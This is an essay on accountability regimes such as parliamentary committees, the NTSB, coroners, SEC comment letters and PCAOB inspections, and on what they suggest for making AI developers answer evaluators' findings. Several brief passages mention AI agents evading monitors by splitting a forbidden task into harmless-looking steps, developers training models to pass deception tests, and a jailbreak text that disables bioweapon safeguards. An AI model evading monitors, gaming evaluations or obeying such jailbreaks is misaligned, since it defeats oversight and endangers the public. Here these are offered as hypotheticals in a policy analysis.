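Rewriting electoral law would have taken years, but some of the committee's other requests were small. It asked the government to commit to consulting for three months before issuing future policy statements for the Electoral Commission, which would have cost very little. The government refused that too. Ministers may have disliked giving up some control over the timing, a real drawback for them even if an outsider would overlook it. The government's rejection of every request doesn't show whether it was right, but voters and later ministers can see from the committee's list exactly what it turned down.

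The same committee had recommended a bill to set up a cross-party commission on how England is governed. It reacted more sharply when the government answered that this would not be "proportionate or desirable". The committee accused ministers of a lack of attention and engagement. It called on Michael Gove, the minister responsible, to account for the response at a public hearing, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Select committee criticises government dismissal of call for cross-party commission*. It also wrote to the leaders of Labour, the Scottish National Party and the Liberal Democrats, urging them to take up the idea.

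Such a hearing could solve a problem with governance codes, where investors tend to react to the refusal and ignore the reasons. A minister with a good reason can explain it to the committee in a few minutes, but one who has not read the report will struggle under questioning. A duty to answer needs to make careless refusals harder for ministers than careful ones, and the threat of being called back does this. It works less well if the committee only wants its recommendations accepted. The government had, for example, given Gove's critics a reason and set out its alternative of devolving power through local deals.

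Ministers also have some control over when they appear. The Liaison Committee expects each secretary of state to face the relevant committee at least three times a year, but the Home Affairs Committee struggled to get regular sessions with the Home Secretary. The Liaison Committee's chair complained by letter on 2 July 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Chair to the Leader of the House* (2026). The Leader of the House replied on 15 July that the Home Secretary would appear on 15 September, according to Beyond the Vote's *Response from the Leader of the House in relation to Ministerial availability* (2026).

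### Tracking recommendations for years

Most committees find it hard to follow up on their old recommendations, and Russell and Benton thought they should do it more. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines how well departments spend public money, has a better system. The government responds to each of its recommendations in documents called Treasury Minutes, where it says whether it agrees and sets a target date for carrying the recommendation out.

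HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* records, for example, that the committee asked the Department for Transport to set out how it would communicate its vision for bus services, including what it wanted to achieve and by when. The government agreed and set a target of April 2026. Anyone could therefore check in May whether the department had published the vision, although publishing it may not improve bus services.

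HM Treasury then reports on every recommendation that is still outstanding. The 22nd edition of its *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* goes back to the 2017–19 parliamentary session. Some of those promises are still listed even though the responsible minister will have changed several times since they were made.

However, the government writes these progress reports about itself. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracks each of its recommendations for years and publishes the implementation rates. Because the auditor keeps the record, an agency cannot improve its rate just by announcing that it has implemented a recommendation. This is the better model for AI because developers have an interest in declaring their own fixes complete.

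### A standing questioner for AI developers

Fowler and Fox (2019) pointed out in *Evidence to the House of Commons Liaison Committee* that most Commons departmental committees now look well beyond government, at private companies, banks and charities. Liam Byrne's committee did so when it asked Anthropic about METR's report on the acceleration of AI research. Unlike an evaluator with voluntary access, a committee doesn't need permission from the organisation it investigates, and it keeps its right to ask questions after an unfriendly report.

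Committees lack time and technical knowledge. Fowler and Fox noted that some had more than a dozen inquiries open at once, and MPs are unlikely to notice when a developer answers a finding about one safety test with results from an easier one, though an evaluator would. The Public Accounts Committee deals with this problem by relying on the National Audit Office, whose staff investigate in detail and publish their work before MPs question the officials responsible. For AI, an evaluator could likewise supply a numbered list of findings and check the repairs, while the committee demands the replies.

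Such an arrangement could start without a new law, because a committee can already write to any developer and publish the reply. The committee would have less power over a company than over a minister. Ministers sit in Parliament and need its support to stay in office, while the largest AI developers have their headquarters and most of their senior staff in the United States. Their executives could decline a British invitation with few consequences, unless they were worried that Parliament might respond with legislation. A committee of the US Congress could put more pressure on them.

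## How safety recommendations from accident investigators and coroners are answered

Accident investigators and coroners resemble AI evaluators more than MPs do. They study one failure in detail and recommend changes that might prevent another, but they cannot make anyone act. Several countries therefore legally require recipients to reply. American transport investigators also publish a grade for each reply, so their records show what happens when the body that made a recommendation judges the response.

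### Deadlines for both sides

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and water. It cannot order changes. When the Board sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the Secretary must answer within 90 days, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. This duty dates back to a 1975 law. The Secretary's department includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and most of the other transport regulators.

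The department must state in its answer whether it will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for whatever it adopts and detailed reasons for whatever it refuses. The Board must put every recommendation and response in a free public database. The Secretary must also report to Congress every year on airline safety recommendations, covering unfinished work, missed deadlines and the past year's refusals.

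This is close to what Charnock and colleagues propose for AI developers, except that the statute binds a government department, not companies. The Board asks everyone else to reply within 90 days too, or 30 for urgent matters, and to send an update at least once a year, according to the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*. An airline or manufacturer can ignore the request without breaking this law.

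Under Article 18 of Regulation 996/2010, the EU law on aviation accident investigations, anyone who receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to tell the investigators what they have done or are considering, or why they will do nothing. The investigators then have 60 days to say whether the reply is adequate, and they must give reasons if they disagree with a refusal to act.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates aircraft and airlines, publishes its replies to accident investigators' safety recommendations. The replies annexed to its *2013 Annual Safety Recommendations Review* fill about 160 pages. In its review for 2023, EASA also reported how investigators had assessed its replies since 2019.

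The American statute sets no deadline for the Board's assessment. A developer would have good reason to want one, because a reasoned refusal looks like an unresolved failure if the evaluator never responds to it. Having to justify disagreeing with a refusal should also make evaluators read it more carefully.

### How the NTSB grades replies

Staff in the Board's Safety Recommendations Division evaluate each reply and draft a response, which the Board's members must approve. The response gives the recommendation a status, which the Board can change as work proceeds. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* defines more than a dozen statuses, of which these are the most important.

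| Status | When the Board uses it |
|---|---|
| Open: Await Response | The recipient has not replied yet |
| Open: Acceptable Response | The recipient plans to do what the Board asked |
| Open: Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the Board wants it to think again |
| Closed: Acceptable Action | The recipient has done what the Board asked |
| Closed: Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient has met the Board's aim in another way |
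| Closed: Reconsidered | The recipient refused and convinced the Board, had already complied, or was the wrong recipient |
| Closed: Unacceptable Action | The recipient refuses, and the Board sees no point in arguing further |
| Closed: Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | The recipient never replied |

The scale distinguishes promised fixes from completed ones, so a recipient cannot get a closed, acceptable grade just by announcing a plan. It also covers cases where the developer accepts a finding but prefers a different fix. Under these definitions, a recommendation that OpenAI promised to adopt would have stayed open until METR had checked the work.

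The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) seldom closes a recommendation as "reconsidered", a status that should protect recipients who refuse for good reasons, much as the European Systemic Risk Board's "inaction sufficiently explained" does. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) tracks all 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019. By January 2025, the NTSB had closed 29 as unacceptable and 4 as reconsidered. Those 4 were typically reconsidered because the recipient had acted in the weeks before the recommendation formally arrived, so hardly any recipients appear to have persuaded the NTSB to drop a recommendation by arguing against it.

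The Board's recommendations may nearly always be right, or investigators who have spent a year on an accident may find it hard to admit that their remedy was bad. An AI evaluator that graded replies to its own findings would also be tempted to defend them. A second evaluator could guard against this by judging disputed refusals.

Under a 2024 law, when the Board closes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation or the Coast Guard as unacceptable, it must summarize the recipient's response and its own reasoning for Congress.

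This work takes staff time. In 2025 the division analysed 132 replies, held 62 meetings with recipients and others, and made 138 follow-up calls and emails, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. A grader of AI developers would have fewer recipients to follow up with, but it would often need to retest a model to determine whether a fix worked.

### What the acceptance rate leaves out

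The NTSB's overall record looks very good. Its *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists an acceptance rate of 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008, with little change in between. Because the figures are so steady, they are probably cumulative rates going back to 1967, when the NTSB began. If so, a bad year would barely change them.

Roggow's figures for a single five-year batch look worse.

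| Outcome by January 2025 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, acceptable | 80 | 43% |
| Closed, unacceptable | 29 | 16% |
| Closed, reconsidered | 4 | 2% |
| Closed, no longer applicable | 5 | 3% |
| Open, acceptable response | 55 | 29% |
| Open, unacceptable response | 14 | 7% |

Between five and ten years after the Board made these recommendations, recipients had completed fewer than half of them to its satisfaction. The rate is 73% if we count only those the Board had closed as acceptable or unacceptable. That excludes every refusal the Board is still disputing, so a body that grades the responses to its own recommendations can raise its published rate by leaving refused recommendations open.

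At the end of 2025, 197 of the Board's recommendations to the department's agencies and the Coast Guard were still open with responses the Board had rated unacceptable. That year it closed only 7 recommendations to the same bodies with that rating. Of the open ones, 62 were addressed to the road safety regulator, 60 to the FAA and 38 to the Federal Railroad Administration.

An overall rate can also hide one recipient that refuses almost everything. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism centre's finding that the railroad regulator had acted on only 5 of 81 recommendations. For AI, a rate for each developer would be more informative than one for the industry.

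Recipients can act quickly when the Board identifies an urgent danger and the regulator already has the power to remove it. In 2018 the Board asked the FAA to ban open-door passenger flights that used harnesses people could not easily release, and the FAA did so three days later. But the recommendations that the Board had closed by January 2025 had been open for an average of 1,381 days, or nearly four years. The Board repeated one of them, for safety management systems at charter and commuter operators, seven times before the FAA issued the rule in 2024.

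### A cockpit display the FAA would not require

The Board's longest recent disagreement with the FAA concerns ADS-B, a system aircraft use to broadcast their positions. The FAA requires the transmitter, ADS-B Out, in much of American airspace, but it has not required the receiver, ADS-B In, which can show pilots the traffic around them. The Board has urged the FAA to require the receiver since at least 2008, when the FAA was writing the transmitter rule.

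In 2019 two sightseeing aircraft collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing six people. Two years later the Board recommended that the FAA require both parts of the system, with traffic alerts, on commuter and charter flights. According to published correspondence traced by The Air Current, an aviation news site, the FAA agreed that such systems "contribute to aviation safety" but preferred to encourage airlines to adopt them voluntarily, because writing a rule could "take several years". The Board replied in 2022 that this was not enough.

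The FAA took almost a year and a half to reply that its existing requirements "adequately address the needs of aviation safety" and that it would not pursue further ones. It repeated this in 2024. The statement is boilerplate and gives no evidence. The statute calls for detailed reasons, but when the reasons were poor, the Board could do little beyond giving the response a poor grade.

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. Neither aircraft had a full ADS-B In installation. A year later Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told a Senate committee that the system would have alerted the helicopter's pilots, who received no alert, 48 seconds before the collision. In her remarks, which the NTSB published, she also said the airliner's crew would have had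 59 seconds of warning instead of about 19.

The 2021 recommendation covered commuter and charter flights, so adopting it would not have put a display in either aircraft, and the FAA's refusal cannot be said to have caused these deaths. The Board's broader 2008 request might have put a display in the airliner, though probably not in the Army's helicopter. Still, the FAA repeatedly turned down a technology that the Board thinks would have prevented the collision.

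The FAA also had reasons that it barely mentioned in its letters. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* notes that a requirement raises practical and cost questions. Homendy answered that a receiver for a small aircraft costs a few hundred dollars and that American Airlines had already equipped more than 300 Airbus jets. If the FAA had published a cost estimate in 2023, the Board could have challenged it then, and Congress could have judged who was right.

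The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Report AIR-26-02* (2026) makes 50 recommendations about the collision, 33 of them to the FAA. The Board published the FAA's answers on 18 May 2026, the last day of the 90-day window. This time the FAA said it would "initiate rulemaking" on ADS-B In, but that Congress might dictate the timing or the approach. It said it was "reviewing" or "evaluating" many of the others, often without giving a date. A spokesperson said the FAA had fully dealt with seven recommendations and planned to do the same for more than half by the end of 2027.

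Those answers met the deadline and none was an outright refusal, but an outsider could not tell from many of them what the FAA would do. In July, Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the gaps. Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on a mandate in November but were still arguing about military aircraft.

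After the collision, the public record let Homendy show senators a dated series of warnings and refusals, and the FAA could not claim that it had not been told. But the record had been public for years before the collision, and neither the FAA nor Congress had acted on it. A developer's published refusal might similarly have little effect until something went wrong, although a developer that expected to be quoted afterwards might write, or decide, more carefully.

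### Coroners in Victoria

Coroners investigate sudden and unexplained deaths, and in some countries they also recommend ways to prevent similar deaths. Organisations in the Australian state of Victoria had a reputation for ignoring their recommendations.

Since November 2009, Victoria has required any public authority or other entity that receives a coroner's recommendation to reply in writing within three months, stating what action it has taken, if any. Ministers are exempt. The Coroners Court must publish the replies online beside the findings.

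Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *What happens to coroners’ recommendations for improving public health and safety?*, surveyed recipients from the first 33 months. They asked the most senior person who knew about each reply, in confidence and on average 13 months after the recommendation, rather than rely on the published replies, which they said could be unclear and non-specific. They approached 153 organisations, counting each organisation once per case, and the 90 that responded had received 164 recommendations. Just over half of the 90 were government departments, statutory authorities or regulators, and only five were private companies, so they are an imperfect match for AI developers.

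| What the organisation said it had done | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acted because of the recommendation | 60 | 37% |
| Taken the recommended action for another reason | 59 | 36% |
| Not taken the recommended action | 45 | 27% |

The middle group makes an acceptance rate hard to interpret, since a recipient can truthfully accept a recommendation it has already met. Coroners made their recommendations an average of 35 months after the death, and by then many organisations had investigated and fixed the problem. Only six of the 59 actions came about partly because the organisation expected a recommendation. That gives little support to what British officials told Russell and Benton, that people act early because they fear scrutiny, though organisations may not like to admit that motive.

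The organisations that refused mostly said the action was impractical, irrelevant to their work or too expensive. Sutherland and colleagues did not check these claims. They point out that coroners consider the benefit to society but are poorly equipped to judge what a change would cost the organisation making it. AI evaluators have a similar difficulty unless they know a developer's systems well.

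Of the 90 organisations, 71 put the cost of preparing their response below A$20,000, including 20 that said it cost nothing. In the model of the developer's choice, a low cost of replying puts little pressure on anyone to make a repair, so the duty would have to work mainly through publicity. There is some evidence that it did. Of the 60 recommendations they acted on, organisations rated their reputation as an important reason for acting on 37, and knowing that they had to reply and that the reply would go online as an important reason for 31.

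They also named the prevention of future harm as important for 56 of the 60. People like to give that reason, and respondents could rate several reasons as important, so these answers don't show what they would have done without the duty. Most of the changes were also modest, usually involving training or new procedures, and 42 of the 74 organisations that made changes put the cost below A$50,000. The model predicts this, but Sutherland and colleagues did not collect costs for the recommendations that organisations refused, so it is unknown whether those would have cost more.

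The study probably makes organisations look more responsive than they were. The researchers treat the share of recommendations that organisations said they acted on as an upper limit, because they may have exaggerated. Three organisations that had received recommendations in 34 cases opted out in advance, so the study left out some of the organisations that coroners wrote to most often. The researchers surveyed only organisations that had already replied to the coroner, so the study cannot show how many ignored the duty altogether.

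### Coroners in England and Wales

In England and Wales, a coroner who finds a continuing risk to life must send a prevention of future deaths report to whoever may be able to reduce it. The recipient has 56 days to respond, according to the Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. The coroner's report sets out concerns and leaves the remedy to the recipient, so in the terms used for AI, the recipient must answer a finding rather than a recommendation.

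The threshold for a report is fairly low. The Chief Coroner's *Chapter 16* explains that the risk need not have contributed to the death under investigation, so a coroner who learns of an unrelated hazard must report that too. An AI evaluator hired to test one safeguard could usefully have the same duty to report a weakness it finds in another.

The Chief Coroner normally publishes the reports and the replies. The Chief Coroner's *Prevention of future deaths report and response publication process* (2026) explains that public scrutiny helps people spot common themes and hold recipients to their promises. Nobody grades these replies the way the NTSB grades responses to its recommendations, so a bereaved family can read a hospital's promise to retrain its staff but has no official judgement of whether the training would help.

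It is unclear how many recipients meet the 56-day deadline. Counting the replies on the Chief Coroner's website would not show this, because a missing reply may be late, unwritten or withheld from publication for a good reason. A fair count would need the dates when each recipient received its report and when the coroner received an answer.

The Chief Coroner has also published the names of recipients that did not reply. It is unclear whether this has made others reply, but it might well, since a hospital can get its name off such a list with a short letter. For the same reason, naming would probably increase the number of replies more than it would improve their quality. Researchers could test this by comparing reports whose replies were due shortly before and after the first list appeared, and checking whether the later replies contained specific commitments.

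In the United States, the NTSB has a separate unacceptable grade for recipients that never respond. The CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, gives an unacceptable status to any recommendation without a response after 270 days. Grading is better than keeping a separate list of recipients that don't respond, because a recipient that sends a reply with no substance can still get a bad grade.

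A British coroner could send a report to an AI developer, since the duty covers any organisation that may have power to act. In March 2026 an inquest in Winchester heard that a 16-year-old boy had asked ChatGPT about suicide hours before he took his own life, according to The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT* (2026). It is not clear whether the coroner sent a report to OpenAI, or whether any coroner has sent one to an AI developer.

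Such a report from a coroner would require a developer to explain itself publicly within 56 days to someone it had not invited. No AI evaluator can currently require this. The report could not replace evaluators, because a coroner becomes involved only after a death and must rely on others to work out why a model responded as it did. A British coroner, like a parliamentary committee, also has little power over a company in California.

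### The effect of the duty itself

None of these studies separates the effect of having to reply from the effect of the recommendation itself. Sutherland and colleagues say they did not evaluate Victoria's rule. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with similar recommendations whose recipients did not have to reply, and the available comparisons are crude.

| Comparison | No general duty to reply | Duty to reply | Main reason for doubt |
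|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, before and after the 2009 rule | 39% accepted, at least in part | 37% acted on | The earlier study could not classify 34% of responses |
| Queensland and Victoria | 68% carried out, at least in part | 73% carried out | The Queensland figure covers only public agencies |
| NTSB recommendations closed as acceptable or unacceptable in 2025 | 93% acceptable | 82% acceptable | Regulators receive harder requests |

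Sutherland and colleagues cite Watterson and colleagues (2008) for the earlier Victorian figure and a 2006 review by Queensland's ombudsman for the Queensland figure. The Queensland review did not separate action taken before a recommendation from action taken after it, so the fair comparison is with Victoria's first two groups combined, which make up 73%.

The NTSB's 82% figure is for the Department of Transportation, which must reply by law, and its 93% figure is for everyone else. The Board often asks the department's agencies to write new rules for a whole industry, while it asks others for simpler things. For example, after a train carrying chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, the Board asked a county to update its emergency plans, and the county did.

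Roggow describes a case in which the Board made the same requests of the FAA and three air traffic control contractors. It asked them to teach controllers about recent midair collisions and to brief staff on the errors involved. The three contractors satisfied the Board, but the FAA, the only one of the four with a statutory duty to reply, did not. The contractors were much smaller and may have had more to lose, so the case is weak evidence about what the duty adds. It does show that a body with a duty to answer can still fail to satisfy the Board, even when the request is easy to carry out.

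These comparisons do not suggest that a duty to reply makes a large difference by itself. They are too weak to rule out a small but useful effect, and they cannot show whether the duty improves the reasons that recipients give. Victoria offers a better test because it exempts ministers from the duty. If the duty matters, public authorities should have become more responsive than ministers after November 2009, when only the authorities had to start replying.

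AI evaluators could run a cleaner experiment by listing their recommendations, having someone estimate the cost of each, and choosing at random which ones the developer must answer in public. If the developer carried out the same share of recommendations in both groups, the public answers would seem to have made no difference. However, a developer might deal with the whole list together, so that having to answer some recommendations improved its response to all of them and the effect was hidden. Randomizing between developers or rounds of testing would reduce this risk, but with so few developers, the results would take years to accumulate.

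## What happens when financial regulators publish findings and replies

In June 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock markets, announced that it would start publishing the letters its staff send to companies about problems in their accounts, along with the companies' replies. Companies had been answering such letters in private for years, and the disclosure rules stayed the same. Researchers can therefore compare private answers with public ones, which they cannot do with the records of coroners and accident investigators.

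The regulator of American audit firms, by contrast, publishes some of its criticisms only to punish firms that have not dealt with them.

### How an SEC comment letter works

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires SEC staff to review every listed company at least once every three years. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) explains that staff may read a whole filing, only the financial statements or a single issue, and that they do not disclose how they choose. If a passage seems unclear or in conflict with the rules, they send the company a comment letter. They may ask for more information, a correction, or fuller disclosure in a future filing.

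The company generally answers each comment separately, and its explanation often settles the matter. If not, the staff write again. A company that thinks a comment is mistaken can ask the staff to reconsider, and can appeal as high as the division's director. The staff close the review once they are satisfied, and publish both sides of the correspondence at least 20 business days later.

The SEC reviewed about 3,400 companies in the year to September 2024, and the vast majority of its reviews produced no comment letter, according to Deloitte's *A Roadmap to SEC Comment Letter Considerations, Including Industry Insights*. *Corp Fin Comment Trends* (2026) counts 1,485 exchanges of letters about companies' periodic reports in 2016, 545 in 2021 and 975 in 2024.

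Before the SEC began publishing letters from its reviews in May 2005, anyone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, and a small industry resold them, according to George Mason University's *How Investors Profit from 'Private' SEC Correspondence* (2022). The SEC originally waited at least 45 days after each review to publish the letters, and some investors profited from letters that were not yet public. The SEC (2011) shortened the wait to 20 business days starting in January 2012, but its staff do not always meet that schedule. In 2026 they were about five months behind, according to PLI's *SEC Comment Letter Posting News*.

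### What changed when the letters became public

*The Effect of Enforcement Transparency*, by Miguel Duro, Jonas Heese and Gaizka Ormazabal on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the most direct test. They used freedom-of-information requests to identify private reviews from before the change and compared them with later public ones. Their sample covers letters about annual reports from 1998 to 2013.

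They measured how strongly a company's share price reacts when its earnings differ from what investors expected. Investors should react more to a surprise of a given size if they trust the company's figures. For each review, Duro and colleagues compared this reaction in the 360 days before the review began with the 360 days after. They then estimated the effect of publication as

(after − before, public reviews) − (after − before, private reviews).

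Share prices reacted about 10% more strongly to earnings surprises after public reviews, but their reaction did not clearly change after private ones. For example, a surprise that moved a share price by 2% before a public review would have moved it by about 2.2% afterwards. Compared with companies that had private reviews, those with public reviews also relied less on discretionary accounting adjustments, had to correct their accounts less often and wrote longer explanations.

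More surprisingly, private letters seem to have had little effect on the quality of companies' reports, even though ignoring a letter could lead to more reviews or even an enforcement action. If the same is true of AI developers, an evaluator's private recommendations may achieve less than the developer's polite reply suggests.

The study's main weakness is that nearly all the private reviews came before the public ones. Comparing each company with itself accounts for gradual trends, but not for a change in which companies got letters. The staff were reviewing far more companies by the end because of the 2002 Act, so a letter in 1999 probably went to a more troubled company than one in 2010, and troubled companies may be harder to improve.

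Hutton, Shu and Zheng (2020), in *Regulatory Transparency and the Alignment of Private and Public Enforcement*, addressed this problem by separating the effect of the Act from the effect of publishing letters. They studied 53,892 company-years from 1997 to 2015 and asked whether shareholders sued the same companies that the SEC questioned. The last two columns below are calculated from the shares they report.

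| Period | Company-years with a letter | Lawsuit, if there was a letter | Lawsuit, if there was no letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 to July 2004, letters private | 20.7% | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| August 2004 to June 2015, letters public | 32.2% | 7.8% | 4.1% |

A company with a letter was about 1.7 times as likely to be sued as one without while letters were private, and 1.9 times as likely once they were public. The change looks larger after Hutton and colleagues adjust for factors such as company size, industry and share price swings. They estimate that a letter went with 29% higher odds of a lawsuit before publication (*e*^0.253 ≈ 1.29) and 76% higher odds afterwards (*e*^0.564 ≈ 1.76), so the size of the change depends a good deal on the adjustments.

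They also ran the test on SEC investigations, which the agency still kept secret, and found no such change. A broader shift at the SEC or in the courts is therefore less likely to explain the result.

Hutton and colleagues found that judges were less likely to dismiss lawsuits filed after the relevant letters came out than lawsuits filed before, and that the later suits won larger settlements. This is some of the best evidence that publication raises the chance of punishment from *p* to *q*, as the model of the developer's choice assumes, though lawyers who sue late may simply have had more time to gather other evidence. The model also assumes that readers can tell a good answer from a bad one. These lawyers earn money by reading carefully, unlike the shareholders who ignored companies' explanations under governance codes.

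It is less clear who would read an AI developer's answers this way. Shareholders of a listed developer could sue if its answer showed that the company had misled them. People harmed by a model might also use the answer in court. Lawyers would have little basis for a lawsuit if the finding concerned a danger that had not yet hurt anyone or moved a share price.

### Whether publication makes reviewers work harder

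The SEC's letters give the names and phone numbers of the staff involved and show how well they do their work. In *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators' Effort*, Guo and Tian (2024) used records of which documents SEC staff opened in the agency's filing database. After the change, the staff opened more filings and read a larger share of the documents in each. The increase was greater for companies whose letters were likely to attract public attention.

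Hutton and colleagues found that reviews also got faster, falling from an average of 114 days to 71, though companies replying more promptly could explain some of that. They estimate that companies that later had to correct their accounts became 12.9% more likely to receive a letter. Companies that made large political donations were less likely than others to get a letter before the change and more likely afterwards.

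Duro and colleagues are more cautious about whether the staff improved. They found that public letters were shorter and covered fewer topics, although the SEC assigned relatively more supervisors to them. The shorter letters might be better focused, or the staff might be avoiding arguments in public. Guo and Tian's evidence favours the first explanation, because they found that the staff read more before writing.

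If AI evaluators had to publish their findings alongside developers' replies, outsiders could notice when the evaluators asked only easy questions. But publication could also make evaluators more timid, because one who offends a developer may not be invited back, whereas an SEC reviewer who offends a company will still be reviewing it in three years.

### Companies that learn from other companies' letters

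Publication may also affect companies that receive no letter. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, studied the section of the annual report where companies list their risks. Companies without letters revised this section more the following year if the SEC had questioned the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers.

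Brown and colleagues used software to remove language common to the industry. They found that after the SEC wrote to the industry leader, other companies added more details specific to themselves, rather than just copying the leader's new wording. The SEC was then less likely to question their risk disclosures. This is encouraging, since companies can easily fill risk disclosures with boilerplate.

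Some of this learning would happen without publication. Bills et al. found that lessons from a comment letter also spread through audit offices with several clients in the same industry. AI developers have fewer such go-betweens, although the evaluator METR works with several developers. An evaluator bound by confidentiality may be unable to warn one developer about a weakness it found at another.

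A published exchange could therefore be more useful to the rest of the industry than to the developer involved. If one company admits that its monitoring missed AI agents that split a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps, its rivals can check their own monitors the same week. But Brown and colleagues measured what companies wrote about their risks, not whether they reduced them, and Duro and colleagues likewise measured the quality of reports. Their findings are evidence that publication would make developers describe their testing more fully and honestly, but much weaker evidence that it would make models safer.

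Publication could also backfire if companies read each other's letters to learn what the SEC looks for, then cut corners elsewhere. Duro and colleagues raise this possibility, though their results suggest it did not outweigh the benefits. The risk may be greater for AI, because a developer that learns exactly how an evaluator tests for deception could train its next model to pass.

### Criticisms that stay secret if the firm fixes them

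The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the 2002 Act created after several accounting scandals, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. It publishes the part of each report that covers mistakes in particular audits. Another part contains criticisms of the firm's quality controls, meaning how it trains, supervises and checks its auditors. According to the PCAOB's *Remediation* page, that part stays secret unless the firm fails to address the criticisms to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months.

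Audit firms have an incentive to act on the PCAOB's criticisms because doing so keeps them secret, whereas an SEC letter becomes public whether or not the company does what the staff want. The Act requires this secrecy, so the PCAOB could not drop it without Congress. The rest of the form and content of its reports is mostly up to the Board, according to the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*.

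The firm does not have to solve the problem completely to avoid publication. When the PCAOB published its criticisms of Deloitte in 2011, it explained in its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* that it publishes such criticisms when a firm has not taken "sufficiently meaningful steps" within the year. It added that publication does not mean the firm's controls are worse than those of other firms, and does not reflect anything the firm did after the deadline. If the PCAOB publishes nothing, a client still cannot assume that the firm has completely fixed its controls.

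Some of the largest audit firms have failed this test repeatedly. In February 2025 the PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte and Grant Thornton from its 2021 inspections, the fourth year in a row for both, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues*. A month later it published criticisms of EY from the 2020 inspections, the third time in a row for EY, according to Ho's *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Issues Third Time in a Row*.

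The run of failures is weaker evidence against publication as a penalty than it looks, because criticisms can take years to appear. EY's came out more than four years after the inspection cycle they belonged to, partly because firms negotiate with the PCAOB over whether their fixes are good enough. A firm can therefore go through several more inspections before the public reads about the earliest one. The delay also shows that a 12-month deadline can turn into a much longer wait when the regulator has to judge the repair.

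The threat probably also means less to the biggest firms because their clients have few alternatives. A multinational that leaves Deloitte will most likely move to one of the other three large firms, and may find that the PCAOB has criticized that one too. A small audit firm has more competitors, so it has more to fear. The leading AI developers are more like the large audit firms, since customers who want the most capable models can choose from only a handful of companies.

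Inspection results are usually measured by the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, and that share has recently fallen a great deal. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calls the improvement between the 2024 and 2025 inspections remarkable, even after several years of steady progress. The firms may have improved, or the inspectors may have become easier to satisfy. The secrecy rule probably did not cause such a sudden change, because it has applied for more than twenty years.

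The rule is still in force. The PCAOB published previously secret criticisms from one report in March 2026 and from two more in September. But the PCAOB itself is changing. In June its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans to revamp inspections, according to Cohn's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (2026). The PCAOB has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update* (2026) notes that Christina Ho, until recently a Board member, has called for structural reforms, while Senator Elizabeth Warren wants tougher inspections and enforcement.

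### Publishing everything or only what is not fixed

The two designs give a developer different reasons to make a repair. In the earlier example, a developer that had to answer in public would make any repair with a net cost below $600,000. Suppose publication of the finding also costs it $300,000 in embarrassment, whatever it replies. Under the SEC's design, it bears this cost whether or not it makes the repair, so its decision does not change. Under the PCAOB's design, making the repair avoids the $300,000, so it would make any repair with a net cost below $900,000.

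That advantage depends on how strictly the grader judges the developer's effort. If a token effort is enough to keep the criticism secret, the developer will do no more, and no outsider will be able to object. Publishing every exchange also gives developers a reason to find their own weaknesses before an evaluator arrives, since fixing them afterward will not prevent embarrassment. For the same reason, it may make developers less willing to invite evaluators at all.

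| | Publish every exchange | Publish only what is not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer gains from a repair | A better published answer | Secrecy |
| Who can question a weak repair | Anyone who reads the exchange | Only the grader, until publication |
| What other developers learn | The finding and the answer | Nothing, if the grader accepts the repair |
| Effect on voluntary access | Discourages it more | Discourages it less |

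Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full. If an evaluator discovered a short piece of text that makes a model ignore its safeguards against helping with biological weapons, the developer could, under the SEC's design, redact the text and publish the rest. According to PwC's *The SEC Filing Review Process*, a company that wants part of its reply kept confidential gives the staff the full version and a written request. The staff then publish the redacted version without judging whether the request is justified. The public would learn that the evaluator had found a serious weakness and that the developer had dealt with it, but would have to trust that the redactions hid only the dangerous part.

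The SEC's timing would help too, because its staff publish only after closing the review. By then the developer should have repaired the safeguard, so the text would be less useful to an attacker. But a developer could keep an embarrassing exchange private by dragging out the review. The PCAOB's 12-month limit would prevent this if it applied to every finding and the grader kept to it.

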